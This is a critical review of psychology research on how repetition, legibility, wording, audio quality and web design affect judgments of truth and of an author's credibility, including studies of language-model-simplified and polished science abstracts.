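In the first experiment, 75 people judged whether new and repeated statements were true, after ten minutes and after a week. When a statement was repeated, people spent less time on reading and other steps outside the decision itself, started closer to answering "true", and gathered evidence for "true" faster. All three differences were smaller after a week.

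The second experiment, with 81 people, separated reading from judging. Participants read a question, sometimes one they had seen before, and then judged a one-word answer. They read repeated questions faster and were still biased towards "true", but they no longer gathered evidence faster once the answer appeared. When Stump and colleagues added reading time to response time, they again found faster evidence gathering for repeated questions. They suggest that people begin to weigh the evidence while still reading the question. Adding the shorter reading times may also have made evidence gathering look faster than it was.

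The faster reading is good evidence that repetition makes statements objectively easier to process. But in a diffusion model, faster reading makes people answer sooner without making them more likely to answer "true", so something else must explain why ease leads to belief. The bias towards "true" could explain it, if people take easy reading as a first hint that a statement is true, but they might equally have that bias because they recognise the statement. The faster build-up of evidence is consistent with easier processing of meaning, but also with the referential theory, in which repetition strengthens links in memory.

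A diffusion model also makes the dispute over knowledge depend less on whether people use knowledge or fluency first. A person can start out leaning towards "true" and still answer "false" if their knowledge provides strong enough evidence against the statement. Repetition would then have the least effect on the most blatant falsehoods, even without a rule that knowledge comes first. Stump and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit the results of Shechter and Klauer's first experiment.

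One prediction drawn from the fluency account has failed, namely that people in a hurry should rely more on ease because it is a shortcut. In *Judging fast and slow*, Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021) expected time pressure to increase the effect of repetition, but found in three experiments that it did not. Ye and colleagues likewise found no reliable difference between studies that limited the time for judging and those that did not. People may use ease even when they have plenty of time, or some of the effect may come from memory instead. The average of 0.37 covers the whole effect of repetition, and the share due to ease is unknown.

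## Clear print, rhyme and concrete wording in judgments of truth

Repeating a statement leaves a memory of its content, but printing it in a darker colour only makes it easier to read. If people find clearly printed statements more believable, memory of the content can't be the reason.

### Easy and hard colours

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates whether 32 statements were true. Each statement placed a city in a country, such as "Osorno is in Chile." Half named well-known cities and half named obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white screen in colors that were either easy to read (blue or red) or harder to read (green, yellow or light blue).

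Participants judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance, and the easier-to-read ones significantly more often than chance. Reber and Schwarz suggested that easy reading made a statement feel familiar, so people thought they had come across it before and took this as a sign that it was true.

Silva and colleagues found a small effect of color contrast (d = 0.13, compared with 0.49 for repetition) in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast*. If truth ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.13 means that the average easy-to-read statement is rated truer than about 55% of hard-to-read ones. Even if every participant saw both kinds of print, an experiment would need about 465 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a paired difference of 0.13, twice as many as Reber and Schwarz tested.

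In a 2006 experiment, Parks and Toth presented some statements in an easy-to-read style and others in a hard-to-read one. Later writers, including Vogel and colleagues, cite the experiment as evidence that legible fonts make statements seem truer. But Silva and colleagues report that its main effects were not significant and that the only effect involving legibility was an interaction with another variable (d = 0.12).

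At the other extreme, Unkelbach's training experiments produced effects of print contrast between 1.09 and 1.65. These effects show how readily people learn a rule about print, but they are weak evidence of how much print affects people without that training.

### Unexpected ease

One explanation for such uneven results, the discrepancy hypothesis, is that ease affects belief mainly when it is unexpected. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, compare this to lifting a barbell that looks heavy but is a plastic dummy. The lifter notices the lightness because they expected a heavy weight. Wänke and Hansen argue that a change in ease is easier to notice than a steady level and more informative, since it may mean that something in the surroundings has changed.

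The idea comes from research on memory. In a 1998 study by Whittlesea and Williams, people read items aloud and said whether they had seen them earlier. Some items were ordinary words, and others were odd spellings that sounded like words, such as "phrawg". People took longer to process the odd spellings, but more often wrongly said they had seen them before. If ease alone made items feel familiar, people would have made this mistake more often with the ordinary words. The odd spellings apparently felt familiar because they were easier to say than they looked.

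In *Discrepant fluency increases subjective truth*, Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008) asked participants to judge the truth of statements printed in high or low contrast. Each statement followed a series printed in either the same contrast or a different one. High-contrast statements seemed truer than low-contrast ones only when the contrast had just changed. Silva and colleagues give the effect of contrast in this study as 0.51, about four times the figure for Reber and Schwarz.

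Wänke and Hansen extend the hypothesis to repetition. In the usual test, which mixes repeated and new statements, the repeated ones stand out as easier to process. In a 2009 study by Dechêne and colleagues, repeated statements seemed truer when they were mixed with new ones, but not when every statement in the test was repeated. The result fits the hypothesis, but it could also come from how people use rating scales. Someone rating forty obscure claims may expect about half of them to be false and spread their answers accordingly, however easy the claims are to process overall.

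Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, later tried to reproduce the central finding of Hansen and colleagues in two online studies, one of them preregistered. They varied how many high- or low-contrast statements people saw in a row, and in one condition participants calibrated the colours first. Neither a statement's contrast nor an unexpected change in contrast affected how true it seemed. After combining their results with the published studies in a meta-analysis, they concluded that the effect of contrast on judged truth may be less robust than researchers had thought.

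These conceptual replications tested the same idea with a somewhat different procedure, so some detail of the original experiment may have mattered. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster than the pale ones, so the manipulation worked, and differences between people's screens are an unlikely explanation for the failure online. A defender of the hypothesis could still say that faster reading did not feel easier.

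The hypothesis may also fail for print in particular, because a sudden switch from pale letters to dark ones is as noticeable as the ease of reading it produces. People who see why reading has become easier should discount the feeling of ease. This is less of a problem with an odd spelling such as "phrawg", where the source of the ease is hard to identify.

### Whether one kind of ease can replace another

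If ease has the same effect wherever it comes from, the large body of research on repetition is also evidence about print. Schwarz took this position in 2004 and, in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (2018), still treats a single feeling of ease as informing judgments of both beauty and truth, even when its source is incidental. Unkelbach's third experiment supported this view because training with contrast carried over to repetition.

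Silva and colleagues asked whether the link between repetition and truth is as easy to reverse as the link between contrast and truth. They had 45 students judge 60 easy statements, such as "A guitar is a string instrument", and told them after each answer whether they were right. For 20 students, all the false statements appeared in high contrast. The other 25 had read all the false statements earlier in the session, while all the true ones were new. Both groups then judged obscure statements without feedback.

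Students who had trained with contrast showed a reversed effect, calling about 46% of high-contrast statements true and 51% of low-contrast ones. Students who had trained with repetition still called more of the repeated statements true (62%) than of the new ones (54%). Silva and colleagues conclude that people associate truth more strongly with repetition than with clear print, perhaps because true statements come up more often in ordinary life than false ones.

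Another possibility is that the second group never learned the rule. Dark and pale print are easy to tell apart, but to learn that repeated statements were false, students had to recognise which ones were old while answering questions they could settle without thinking about repetition. The sample was also small, and the difference between the groups was only modestly significant (p = 0.039).

In the second experiment, which is more informative, Silva and colleagues again trained people with contrast but then tested them on statements that varied in both contrast and repetition. Unkelbach's test statements had differed only in repetition, so his participants had nothing else to apply their training to. Silva and colleagues analysed the answers of 47 students. After the reversed training, students called low-contrast statements true more often than high-contrast ones (69% against 62%), but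 they also called repeated statements true much more often than new ones (74% against 57%). If the training on contrast had carried over to repetition, the effect of repetition should have been smaller than among students with the ordinary training, or reversed, but it was larger.

People can therefore treat two sources of ease differently when both are present. But repetition probably added more ease than clear print did, so the result doesn't show that people give more weight to ease from repetition than to an equal amount of ease from print. In the same experiment, students answered repeated statements about 0.70 seconds faster than new ones, but high-contrast statements only 0.28 seconds faster than low-contrast ones. A reviewer of the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues raised this objection to the whole line of research, arguing that researchers would have to adjust the manipulations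 until they felt equally easy before comparing kinds of ease.

The experiments of Vogel and colleagues on truth and attractiveness partly answer this objection. In the first, participants knew in advance which judgment they would make, so those who judged attractiveness may have stopped reading the sentences. In the second, 102 people saw each statement for five seconds and learned only after it had disappeared whether to judge its truth or its looks. Both experiments used six-point scales:

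| Judgment | Increase from repeated content | Increase from high contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, first experiment | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Truth, second experiment | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Attractiveness, first experiment | No significant effect | 1.00 |
| Attractiveness, second experiment | 0.16 | 1.28 |

Contrast was clearly not a weak manipulation, since it changed ratings of attractiveness by a full point or more. Yet its effect on judged truth was only about a quarter as large as that of repetition. This fits the idea that people rely on whichever kind of ease seems relevant. However, participants may have disliked the look of pale text on a pale background for reasons unrelated to legibility. In that case, the large effect on attractiveness does not show that contrast made reading much easier, and the reviewer's objection still partly holds.

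Vogel and colleagues also suggest that contrast might matter more when people have no better cue. Participants in their experiments could also rely on repetition, which may have seemed more relevant. The suggestion is reasonable, but studies focused on contrast give it little support. Reber and Schwarz found a very small effect, and Aktepe and Heck found none.

Distinguishing between kinds of ease could also reconcile the fluency account of repetition with a result that seems to contradict it. Unkelbach and Rom found that reading "Othello was the last opera of Verdi" made people respond faster to "Falstaff was the last opera of Verdi" but also made them less inclined to believe it. If faster processing makes a statement seem truer, belief should have increased. Vogel and colleagues reply that response times reflect both how easily people see a sentence and how easily they fit its meaning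 into what they already know, and that only the second matters much for judgments of truth.

This reply makes the fluency account of repetition very similar to the referential theory, and neither gives any reason to expect clear print to have an effect like that of repetition.

### Rhyme

According to Vogel and colleagues, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) found that rhyming aphorisms seem truer than aphorisms that don't rhyme. Ease of processing could explain this, since the first half of a rhyme helps readers anticipate the second. But rhyme is also pleasant, and it makes a sentence sound like a proverb, which people may take as a sign of traditional wisdom.

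A fair test of rhyme also needs sayings that participants don't already know, because people have heard "haste makes waste" many times and "haste makes rubbish" probably never. Even then, aphorisms differ from factual claims such as "Osorno is in Chile". Someone who calls an aphorism accurate may mean that it expresses a thought well, which rhyme can help it do. The finding is therefore weak evidence that rhyme would make people believe a false statement of fact.

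### Concrete wording

Hansen and Wänke reported in 2010 that people find trivia truer when it is worded concretely rather than abstractly. The concrete version of one false statement was "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson," and the abstract version was "The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens." The contrast is based on a theory of language in which a verb such as "wrote" describes a single observable act and so calls up a vivid image that seems easy to check, while "is by" does not.

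In the first experiment, which had 46 participants, the effect size calculated from paired differences was d = 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.78). In a second experiment with the same materials, the effect was smaller, at about 0.29. Other researchers later used the finding in work on political persuasion and eyewitness testimony.

In *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements* (2019), Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons repeated the first experiment twice, each time with about five times as many people. Their study was a Registered Report, so a journal reviewed the plan before they collected any data. Hansen checked the English translations of the 52 original statements and advised on the procedure. The researchers left out any item whose answer a participant claimed to know.

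In the first replication, 246 British and American students filled in paper questionnaires. On a six-point scale, they rated the concrete statements 3.57 on average and the abstract ones 3.54 (d = 0.08). In the second, 220 people did the task online, and the averages were 3.66 and 3.63 (d = 0.11). Neither difference was statistically significant. Henderson and colleagues had calculated beforehand that they could reliably detect an effect of d = 0.228, less than half the original one. Both effects were significantly smaller than that.

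The two replications do not rule out a very small effect. A Bayesian analysis favoured no effect over one of the original size by about 3.5 to 1 in the student data, but by only about 2 to 1 in the online data. Both estimates were in the predicted direction, and pooling them gives a d of about 0.09, roughly a fifth of the original.

Before the replications, Hansen had suggested one reason they might fail. Some of the original statements were about places near Switzerland, where the first study took place. These places might seem remote to British or American readers, and concrete wording might work better for things that feel close. Henderson and colleagues therefore wrote local substitutes. For example, they replaced a claim about the number of bridges in Hamburg with one about surveillance cameras in London. The substitutes made no significant difference in either replication.

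### How much carries over from repetition

Little of the evidence on repetition applies to the look of a text. In direct comparisons by Vogel and colleagues, clear print raised judged truth about a quarter as much as repetition did, and comparing Reber and Schwarz's result with the effect of repetition in general gives a similar ratio. Hansen and colleagues found a larger effect of clear print, but Aktepe and Heck found none in their studies. For an isolated factual claim, the effect of clear print is therefore most plausibly between zero and a d of perhaps 0.1 or 0.2.

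Even that may be too high for ordinary documents. Vogel and colleagues measured contrast as a ratio from 1, where text and background are equally bright, to 21, which is black on white. Their hard-to-read statements had ratios below 1.5, which would make most readers complain. Two professionally produced reports will seldom differ so much in legibility. But these experiments used single sentences that people could make out with a little effort. A long document in poor print might lose credibility because readers miss parts of the argument or give up.

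The effect of wording is harder to assess, because concreteness is only one way in which sentences differ and may have little to do with how easy they are to process. Henderson and colleagues' result casts doubt on the benefit of concrete verbs. But both versions of each statement were about equally long and used equally common words, so the study did not test whether short, common words make a claim more believable than long, rare ones.

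## Wording, typeface and sound in judgments of an author's intelligence and credibility

Many students think long words make them look clever. Oppenheimer (2006) polled 110 Stanford undergraduates for *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, and 86% admitted they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. The strategy has some logic, because students who use more long words in their assignments tend to have higher scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test. But long words also make a text harder to read, and readers may judge the author less favorably as a result.

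### Long words and a hard typeface

Oppenheimer's first experiment used excerpts from six personal statements for graduate study in English literature. For the most complex version, he replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. For an intermediate version, he replaced every third one. Each of 71 students read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant and said how confident they were. Oppenheimer combined the two answers into a scale from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident acceptance). The original essays averaged 0.67, the intermediate ones −0.17 and the most complex ones −2.1. A thesaurus often suggests words that don't quite fit, though, so the complex essays may simply have been badly written.

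Oppenheimer next used two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes, one much more complex than the other. Half of the 39 students knew that Descartes was the author, and both halves rated the author as more intelligent after reading the simpler translation. Knowing that it was Descartes raised the rating by 1.7 points on average, about twice as much as the simpler translation did. Because both translations were published, misused synonyms from a thesaurus can't explain the result, but the simpler version may have come from a better translator.

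The third experiment best addresses the worry about bad editing. From 25 sociology dissertation abstracts, Oppenheimer chose the one with the highest proportion of long words and replaced those words with shorter synonyms. If mechanical substitution spoils prose, the altered version should have made the author look worse, but readers rated its author as more intelligent. Because he chose an extreme case, the result is weak evidence of how much an ordinary abstract would gain.

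In the fourth experiment, Oppenheimer printed the same essay in either Times New Roman or a hard-to-read italic display typeface. The instructions and rating scales matched the essay's typeface, so that students would think the experimenter had chosen it. This design rules out vocabulary and the author's taste in fonts as explanations for any difference in ratings. But if students knew that the experimenter was responsible, they had a reason to discount the difficulty, as they apparently did in a fifth experiment with faint printer toner. Oppenheimer's explanation is that low toner is a much more obvious cause of difficulty than a typeface.

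| Material | Participants | Easier version | Harder version | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions essays (−7 to 7) | 71 | 0.67 | −2.1 | 0.09 |
| Descartes, named as author (1 to 7) | 39 in total | 6.5 | 5.6 | 0.06 for both groups together |
| Descartes, anonymous (1 to 7) | | 4.7 | 4.0 | |
| Dissertation abstract (1 to 7) | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 | 0.05 |
| Typeface (1 to 7) | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 | 0.10 |

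The p-values in the table are calculated from Oppenheimer's printed test statistics. He describes all four effects as reliable, but none is clearly significant at the usual two-sided 5% level, and he says he tested the typeface effect one-sided. A separate correlation in the first experiment, between complexity and admission ratings, is significant at that level (p = 0.04).

Four results in the same direction are better evidence than any one of them. But the typeface experiment had only about a 40% chance of reaching significance in a two-sided test, even if the true effect was as large as the one observed (d = 0.48). When experiments are this small, a series of results all close to the significance threshold can also mean that weaker results went unreported. Direct replications could settle the matter, but they are hard to find.

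The evidence that ease of reading explains the effect of vocabulary is weaker still. Oppenheimer asked students how difficult each passage was and tested whether their answers accounted statistically for the lower ratings. They did in the first experiment, but not reliably in the second or third. Even in the first, students who disliked an essay for other reasons may have been more likely to call it difficult.

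### Intelligence and trust in simplified science writing

Readers can think an author is intelligent without trusting them. In *From complexity to clarity*, Markowitz (2024) measured both judgments using summaries from *PNAS*, a scientific journal whose authors write both an abstract and a short "significance statement" for non-specialists. Markowitz had GPT-4 write its own significance statements from the abstracts, following the journal's instructions to authors. GPT-4's statements were simpler than the scientists' by d = 0.58 on an index of common words, informal style and readability.

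He then selected the pairs that differed most in their use of common words. In one experiment, 274 people each read three summaries drawn from five pairs, and in another, 250 people each read five drawn from twenty pairs. They saw only one version from each pair and rated the scientist who wrote it on seven-point scales:

| Judgment of the scientist | Five pairs: simple | Five pairs: complex | Twenty pairs: simple | Twenty pairs: complex |
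|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 5.00 | 5.15 | 5.07 | 5.24 |
| Credible | 4.72 | 4.47 | 4.81 | 4.73 |
| Trustworthy | 4.70 | 4.42 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

The simple summaries made the scientists seem slightly less intelligent in both experiments. They also made them seem more credible and trustworthy in the first experiment, but in the second these differences shrank to less than a tenth of a point and were not statistically significant. The second experiment used four times as many texts, so its results are more likely to apply to science writing in general. The loss in perceived intelligence is therefore better established than the gain in trust, and it conflicts with Oppenheimer's result.

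The results may conflict because Oppenheimer's substitutions kept the author's claims roughly the same, while GPT-4 wrote new summaries. GPT-4 had only the abstract to work from, whereas the scientists knew the whole study, so the summaries were not matched for content. If GPT-4's simpler versions left out technical detail, readers may have seen less evidence of expertise and given lower intelligence ratings for that reason.

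The gain in trust has other possible explanations too. In the second experiment, readers of the simple versions wrote more accurate summaries of the research, as graded by two language models, so they may have been more trusting because they understood more. Readers also mistakenly thought that the simple versions were more likely to have been written by a human, which would have increased their trust in the scientists if they trust people more than machines.

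Yet the effects on judgments of the scientist were small. None exceeded 0.28 points, even though readers found the simple versions much clearer, by 1.47 points in the first experiment and 1.09 in the second. Markowitz also told participants to base their judgments on how the summary was written, which probably drew more attention to style than it would normally get.

The feelings-as-information account can explain why the two judgments might move in opposite directions. A reader may believe that honest people speak plainly and that clever people do work that is hard to follow. Ease of reading would then make the scientist seem more honest but less intelligent. This explanation is plausible, but Markowitz did not measure such beliefs.

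### Science writing polished by language models

Researchers often ask a language model to polish their prose. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication*, Miletić and Falk (2026) collected prompts that colleagues and students use for this, such as "Please polish the following text". They then had GPT-3.5 follow these prompts on 3,000 paragraphs from papers on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. The polished paragraphs had longer and more complex words and a less varied vocabulary than the originals.

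Word length is a poor measure of how easy a text is to process when other features of the prose change as well. In a pilot study, 20 specialists rated the polished paragraphs as more understandable and more exciting overall, even though their words were longer. The specialists already knew the technical vocabulary, and the model may have improved the grammar and the order of ideas enough to outweigh the longer words.

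Clearer prose did not bring a detectable increase in trust in a study by Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human*. They recruited 69 people with some background in machine learning and showed them abstracts from research papers in that field. Each abstract was either the original, a version that a small language model had edited, or one that the model had written from the rest of the paper. Some participants knew which kind they were reading, while the others had to guess. All of them rated the abstracts on scales from −2 to 2:

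| Version | Clarity, source hidden | Clarity, source shown | Trust, source hidden | Trust, source shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human original | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Edited by the model | 0.82 | 1.38 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by the model | 0.81 | 1.04 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues emphasise that readers rated edited abstracts most favourably. This was true of clarity and trust when the source was shown, although the differences in clarity were not statistically significant. When the source was hidden, edited abstracts had the lowest average trust rating. The study had so few participants that this order could easily be due to chance, so it did not establish that polishing increases trust and is only weak evidence that polishing reduces it.

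Knowing the source seems to have mattered at least as much as the editing. Readers who knew the source gave all three versions higher average ratings for trust and clarity. When they then saw the three side by side, they strongly preferred the edited one. Perhaps they liked the idea of a human author with a machine editor, in which case their preference is weak evidence about the effect of ease of reading.

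Readers asked to guess who wrote each abstract were right 35 times out of 98, about as often as chance would predict. They judged 20 of the 33 model-written abstracts to be purely human work. Their guesses still affected their ratings, including those for credibility, and they tended to favour abstracts they believed a human had written. A study that hides the source can therefore still measure attitudes to AI unless it also asks readers who they think wrote the text.

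Both studies used models much weaker than current ones, so their results may not apply to the prose researchers get from a model today.

### Accents, microphones and names

If difficulty lowers people's opinion of an author, it should also lower their opinion of a speaker who is hard to follow. Lev-Ari and Keysar reported in 2010 that people found trivia less believable when they heard it in a foreign accent. The speakers were only reading statements the experimenters had given them, so listeners had no reason to judge the statements by what a foreigner was likely to know. Other researchers have had mixed results replicating the effect.

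Accents make the effect of fluency hard to isolate because they also identify the speaker's group. *Essentialist beliefs about accented speakers moderate the effect of processing fluency* distinguishes two routes to bias. Listeners may apply a stereotype about the group, or they may find the speech hard to process and blame the speaker for their frustration. According to the study, how much ease of processing affects a speaker's perceived employability depends on listeners' essentialist beliefs, roughly the idea that members of a group share a deep, fixed nature. If so, the two routes are not independent, and researchers cannot isolate the effect of one by subtracting the effect of the other.

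*Exposure to nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort and improves social judgments* found that listeners rated a speaker as more competent and warmer on trials where listening took less effort. This link was about as strong for native accents as for foreign ones, so prejudice against foreigners can't fully explain it. But effort and intelligibility accounted for less than 7% of the variation in any of the judgments. A pleasant, confident voice might also be both easier to follow and more likeable, which could explain some of the link.

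Experimenters can avoid the problem of group stereotypes by degrading the recording itself, since poor audio quality doesn't reveal a speaker's nationality. Newman and Schwarz (2018) noted that most research on fluency and credibility had used trivia, and asked whether a scientist's authority would protect them from the effects of bad sound. People still thought less of both the researcher and the research when the recording was poor.

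Walter-Terrill, Ongchoco and Scholl reported a much larger series of experiments in 2025. They explain in a conference abstract, *Are effects of perceptual (dis)fluency on social judgments specific to visual processing*, that they wanted to know whether poor sound affects listeners the way hard-to-read fonts affect readers. According to Scientific American, more than 5,100 people heard one of three scripts, spoken by a human or a computer. Listeners judged tinny voices less credible, intelligent, employable and attractive as a date. Transcriptions by some listeners showed that they had understood the words.

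People were more willing to hire a sales manager when his job application was played in clear rather than tinny sound (d = 0.35 with a human voice and 0.43 with a computer voice). The effect on his perceived intelligence was smaller (d = 0.20), which may be a sign that fluency does not fully explain the hiring result. A bad recording might make him seem careless, and an employer could reasonably count that against him without thinking him any less intelligent.

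Barnstone (2025), in *Replication of Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment*, used the same hiring recordings and found no effect of sound quality on willingness to hire. His self-published, preregistered study had 217 participants after exclusions, down from 248. This gave it a nearly 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43, but closer to a 70% chance of detecting one of 0.35. The sample was too small to test the effect on intelligence properly.

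One change in the procedure might have mattered, though Barnstone did not expect it to. In the original experiments, people about to hear the tinny application first adjusted their volume with a tinny sample, whereas in the replication everyone used a clear one. The clear sample may have made it easier to notice that the poor recording was a technical fault, and so to discount it. But the discrepancy hypothesis predicts the opposite, because bad sound should feel harder to process straight after good sound.

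His result does not outweigh a much larger series, especially as an independent study of video interviews supports the effect on hiring. In *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews*, participants rated candidates with good sound and pictures as more employable than those with poor ones (6.91 against 6.33, d = 0.44), even though some participants had been warned about this bias. The evidence on whether they also liked those candidates more was inconclusive. A general dislike of poor recordings would probably have affected both ratings. But candidates, like the sales manager, may seem responsible for their own equipment, so the study doesn't separate the effect of easier processing from that of visible care.

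In a 2009 experiment by Song and Schwarz, people judged food additives with hard-to-pronounce names to be more harmful, a finding that Editors Canada cites as a reason to avoid difficult words. Bahník and Vranka later replicated the effect with the original names but not with a new set, so something about the original names may have caused it. Even a dependable effect would be only indirect evidence about authors, because it concerns the safety of a substance rather than the credibility of a person. An additive with an awkward name may sound like an industrial chemical, but an author's unusual surname doesn't.

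### When complex wording helps

Technical language might raise a reader's opinion when the reader expects the subject to be difficult. Galak and Nelson tested this idea in three studies, according to an abstract quoted in kitchen table math's *The virtues of opaque prose* (2013). They made text harder to process by manipulating its font or the reader's facial expression. Readers judged difficult text to be of higher quality when they thought its source meant to inform rather than entertain them. This supports the view that people interpret difficulty in light of a text's purpose. However, the abstract only describes a comparison of difficult text from these two kinds of source, so it does not show that readers would think better of an informative text if it were harder to read than necessary.

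Studies of real texts also find that more difficult writing is sometimes more successful. Krashen, in *academic jibberish*, cites a 1988 study by Nell in which students, librarians and literature lecturers all rated passages with longer words and sentences higher for literary merit. *The predictive utility of word familiarity for online engagements and funding* analysed about 1.1 million data points from 12 samples. Common words were associated with better outcomes on social media, in academia and in entertainment, but charity appeals and applications for American medical research grants attracted more money when their language was more complex. The study's explanation is that people value complexity when they associate effort with worth.

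Neither finding shows that longer words caused the success. A novelist with subtle ideas may need longer sentences, and a grant applicant with a specialised project needs specialised terms. Oppenheimer accepted that a long word is sometimes the right one and limited his conclusion to needless complexity. He also suggested that experts may find jargon easy to process and think an author who doesn't use it is an outsider, though he tested only students.

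Plain wording is therefore most likely to help an author when longer words would add no meaning, as in Oppenheimer's third experiment. It can also help readers who would otherwise not understand the text, and they may then trust the author slightly more. Complex wording is more likely to help when readers are judging expertise and the wording conveys knowledge that a simpler version would leave out. This supports keeping a precise technical term even if it makes the text harder to read, but not replacing "use" with "utilize".

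## Visual design and the credibility of websites

A website gives visitors much more to judge than wording and typeface, including who owns it, how many advertisements it carries and how well it is organised. In the early 2000s, researchers at Stanford University tried to find out which of these things people notice. Their study did not quite measure how many users judge a site's credibility by its looks, although people often cite it as showing that nearly half do.

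### What people mentioned

For *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?* (2002), Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues had 2,684 people compare live websites. Charities recruited the participants and received five dollars for each one who finished. A program assigned each person to one of ten categories of site, such as health or news, and picked two of the ten sites in that category. The person visited both, said which was more credible and could add comments explaining why.

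Two coders independently marked the topics in each of the 2,440 comments, and a third settled their disagreements. A comment could count under several topics, so one saying that a site looked professional but seemed biased counted under both design and bias. The topic "design look" covered layout, typography, white space, images and colours. It appeared in 46.1% of comments, ahead of the organisation of the information (28.5%) and its breadth or focus (25.1%). Fewer than 1% mentioned a privacy policy.

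| Type of site | Comments mentioning design look | Comments mentioning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 54.6% | 8.0% |
| Search engines | 52.6% | 7.1% |
| Travel | 50.5% | 11.1% |
| Sports | 48.8% | 16.1% |
| Entertainment | 46.8% | 16.3% |
| E-commerce | 46.2% | 15.5% |
| Health | 41.8% | 18.7% |
| News | 39.6% | 21.7% |
| Nonprofit | 39.4% | 13.5% |
| Opinion or review | 38.1% | 25.4% |

Each type of site received about 244 comments on average, so differences of a few points could easily be chance, but the gap between finance and review sites is probably too large for that. People generally mentioned looks most often on the sites where they mentioned accuracy least. Fogg and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known enough about finance to assess the information, and so relied more on appearance, reputation and the company's apparent motives. That explanation works less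 well for search engines, which anyone can test by typing in a query. People may have mentioned accuracy less there because search engines contain few claims of their own.

### Noticing and interpreting

Surveys had given a different picture. In a poll of 1,500 American internet users earlier that year, people said that features such as a privacy policy were vital to a site's credibility. Fogg, in *Prominence-Interpretation Theory*, explains the conflict by separating two steps. A visitor must first notice a feature (prominence) and then decide whether it is a good or bad sign (interpretation). If either step is missing, the feature has no effect:

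Prominence × Interpretation = Credibility impact

If a privacy policy would add 2 points to a visitor's rating of a site, but only 1% of visitors notice it, the average gain is 0.02 points. If an attractive layout adds half a point and 90% of visitors notice it, the average gain is 0.45 points. The pollsters had asked about interpretation, by naming the privacy policy and asking how much it mattered. People who visited real sites hardly ever mentioned one.

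The same feature can also help or hurt a site's credibility, depending on the visitor. Fogg gives the example of a Bible verse on a news site, which will make some visitors trust the site more and others less. Participants also often criticised slick design, and one complained that a site seemed to be the work of a marketing team.

Fogg's prominence-interpretation theory is easy to fit to results after the fact. In a 1999 experiment, typing errors on a web page damaged its credibility more when readers needed the information more urgently. Fogg attributes this to prominence, arguing that more involved readers notice more errors. But readers with an urgent need might notice the same errors as anyone else and mind them more, which would make the effect a matter of interpretation. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenter would have had to ask readers which errors they had seen.

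The theory also fits poorly with research on fluency. It holds that a feature nobody notices has no effect, whereas discounting implies that clear print affects belief most when readers don't notice it. The two views are compatible if readers notice the ease of reading but not its source. In that case, asking people what they noticed about a page would miss some of what influenced them.

### Whether design was the main influence

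In InternetNews' *Study: For Site Cred, Looks Matter*, Fogg called looking good "the primary test" people apply to a website. Participants' comments are weak evidence for this, because people don't always know what influenced them and looks are easy to mention. One participant preferred the health site InteliHealth to the Mayo Clinic's, admitted not really knowing why, and suggested it might be the page layout or the colours.

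People may also have relied on things they didn't mention. Only 5.1% of comments on search engines referred to name recognition or reputation, yet Google and Yahoo ranked first and second among the search engines. Familiarity may have helped them, but they may also have worked better than the others. A well-known name was not enough by itself, since Priceline ranked second to last among the travel sites.

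The ranking of the topics depends partly on how the researchers divided them. "Design look" was one broad topic, while comments about content were split between focus (25.1% of comments), usefulness (14.8%), accuracy (14.3%), bias (11.6%) and clarity (3.7%). A single "content" topic would have covered 69.5% of comments if none had mentioned more than one of these five. Some must have, so the true figure is lower, but it could still exceed the 46.1% for design look. Fogg and colleagues acknowledge that design look may have been their broadest category and advise readers to treat the percentages as approximate.

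Later writers have reported these figures less carefully. *Aesthetics and credibility in web site design* (Robins and Holmes, 2008) adds the 46.1% for design look to the 28.5% for the organisation of information and reports that nearly 75% of respondents judged credibility by presentation. Many comments may have mentioned both, so the combined share could be anywhere from 46.1% to 74.6%. The figures are also percentages of comments rather than people, and participants could leave the comment box empty.

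### How experts judged the same sites

In a parallel study, *Experts vs. Online Consumers*, Stanford, Tauber and colleagues (2002) asked eight health experts and seven finance experts to evaluate the health and finance sites. Each expert compared five pairs of sites in their field and then ranked all ten.

The experts seldom mentioned design. It came up in 7.6% of the health experts' comments, compared with 41.8% of ordinary users' comments on the same sites, and in 16.4% of the finance experts' comments, compared with 54.6% of ordinary users'. Health experts wrote most often about the reputation of the organisation behind a site (43.9%) and whether the site cited its sources (25.8%). Finance experts were more concerned with how much information a site offered, what the company wanted from investors and whether the information was biased.

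Yet the two groups ranked the sites in much the same order. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, is about 0.86 for health and 0.82 for finance. This is hard to reconcile with Stanford and colleagues' conclusion that the public is poor at judging credibility. Either ordinary users considered substance more than their comments suggest, or the better sites also looked better, so judging by looks gave roughly the right answer. The researchers had also deliberately chosen sites that varied widely in quality, which made agreement easier.

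The largest disagreement was over ShareBuilder, a discount broker. Ordinary users ranked it third of the ten finance sites, while the experts ranked it in a tie for seventh. One expert called the site clear and easy to use but thought it had little information, and others objected that it pushed people to trade more often. Looks would probably mislead users about a site like this, because an attractive design costs a broker much less than impartial advice does, but this is only one site out of twenty.

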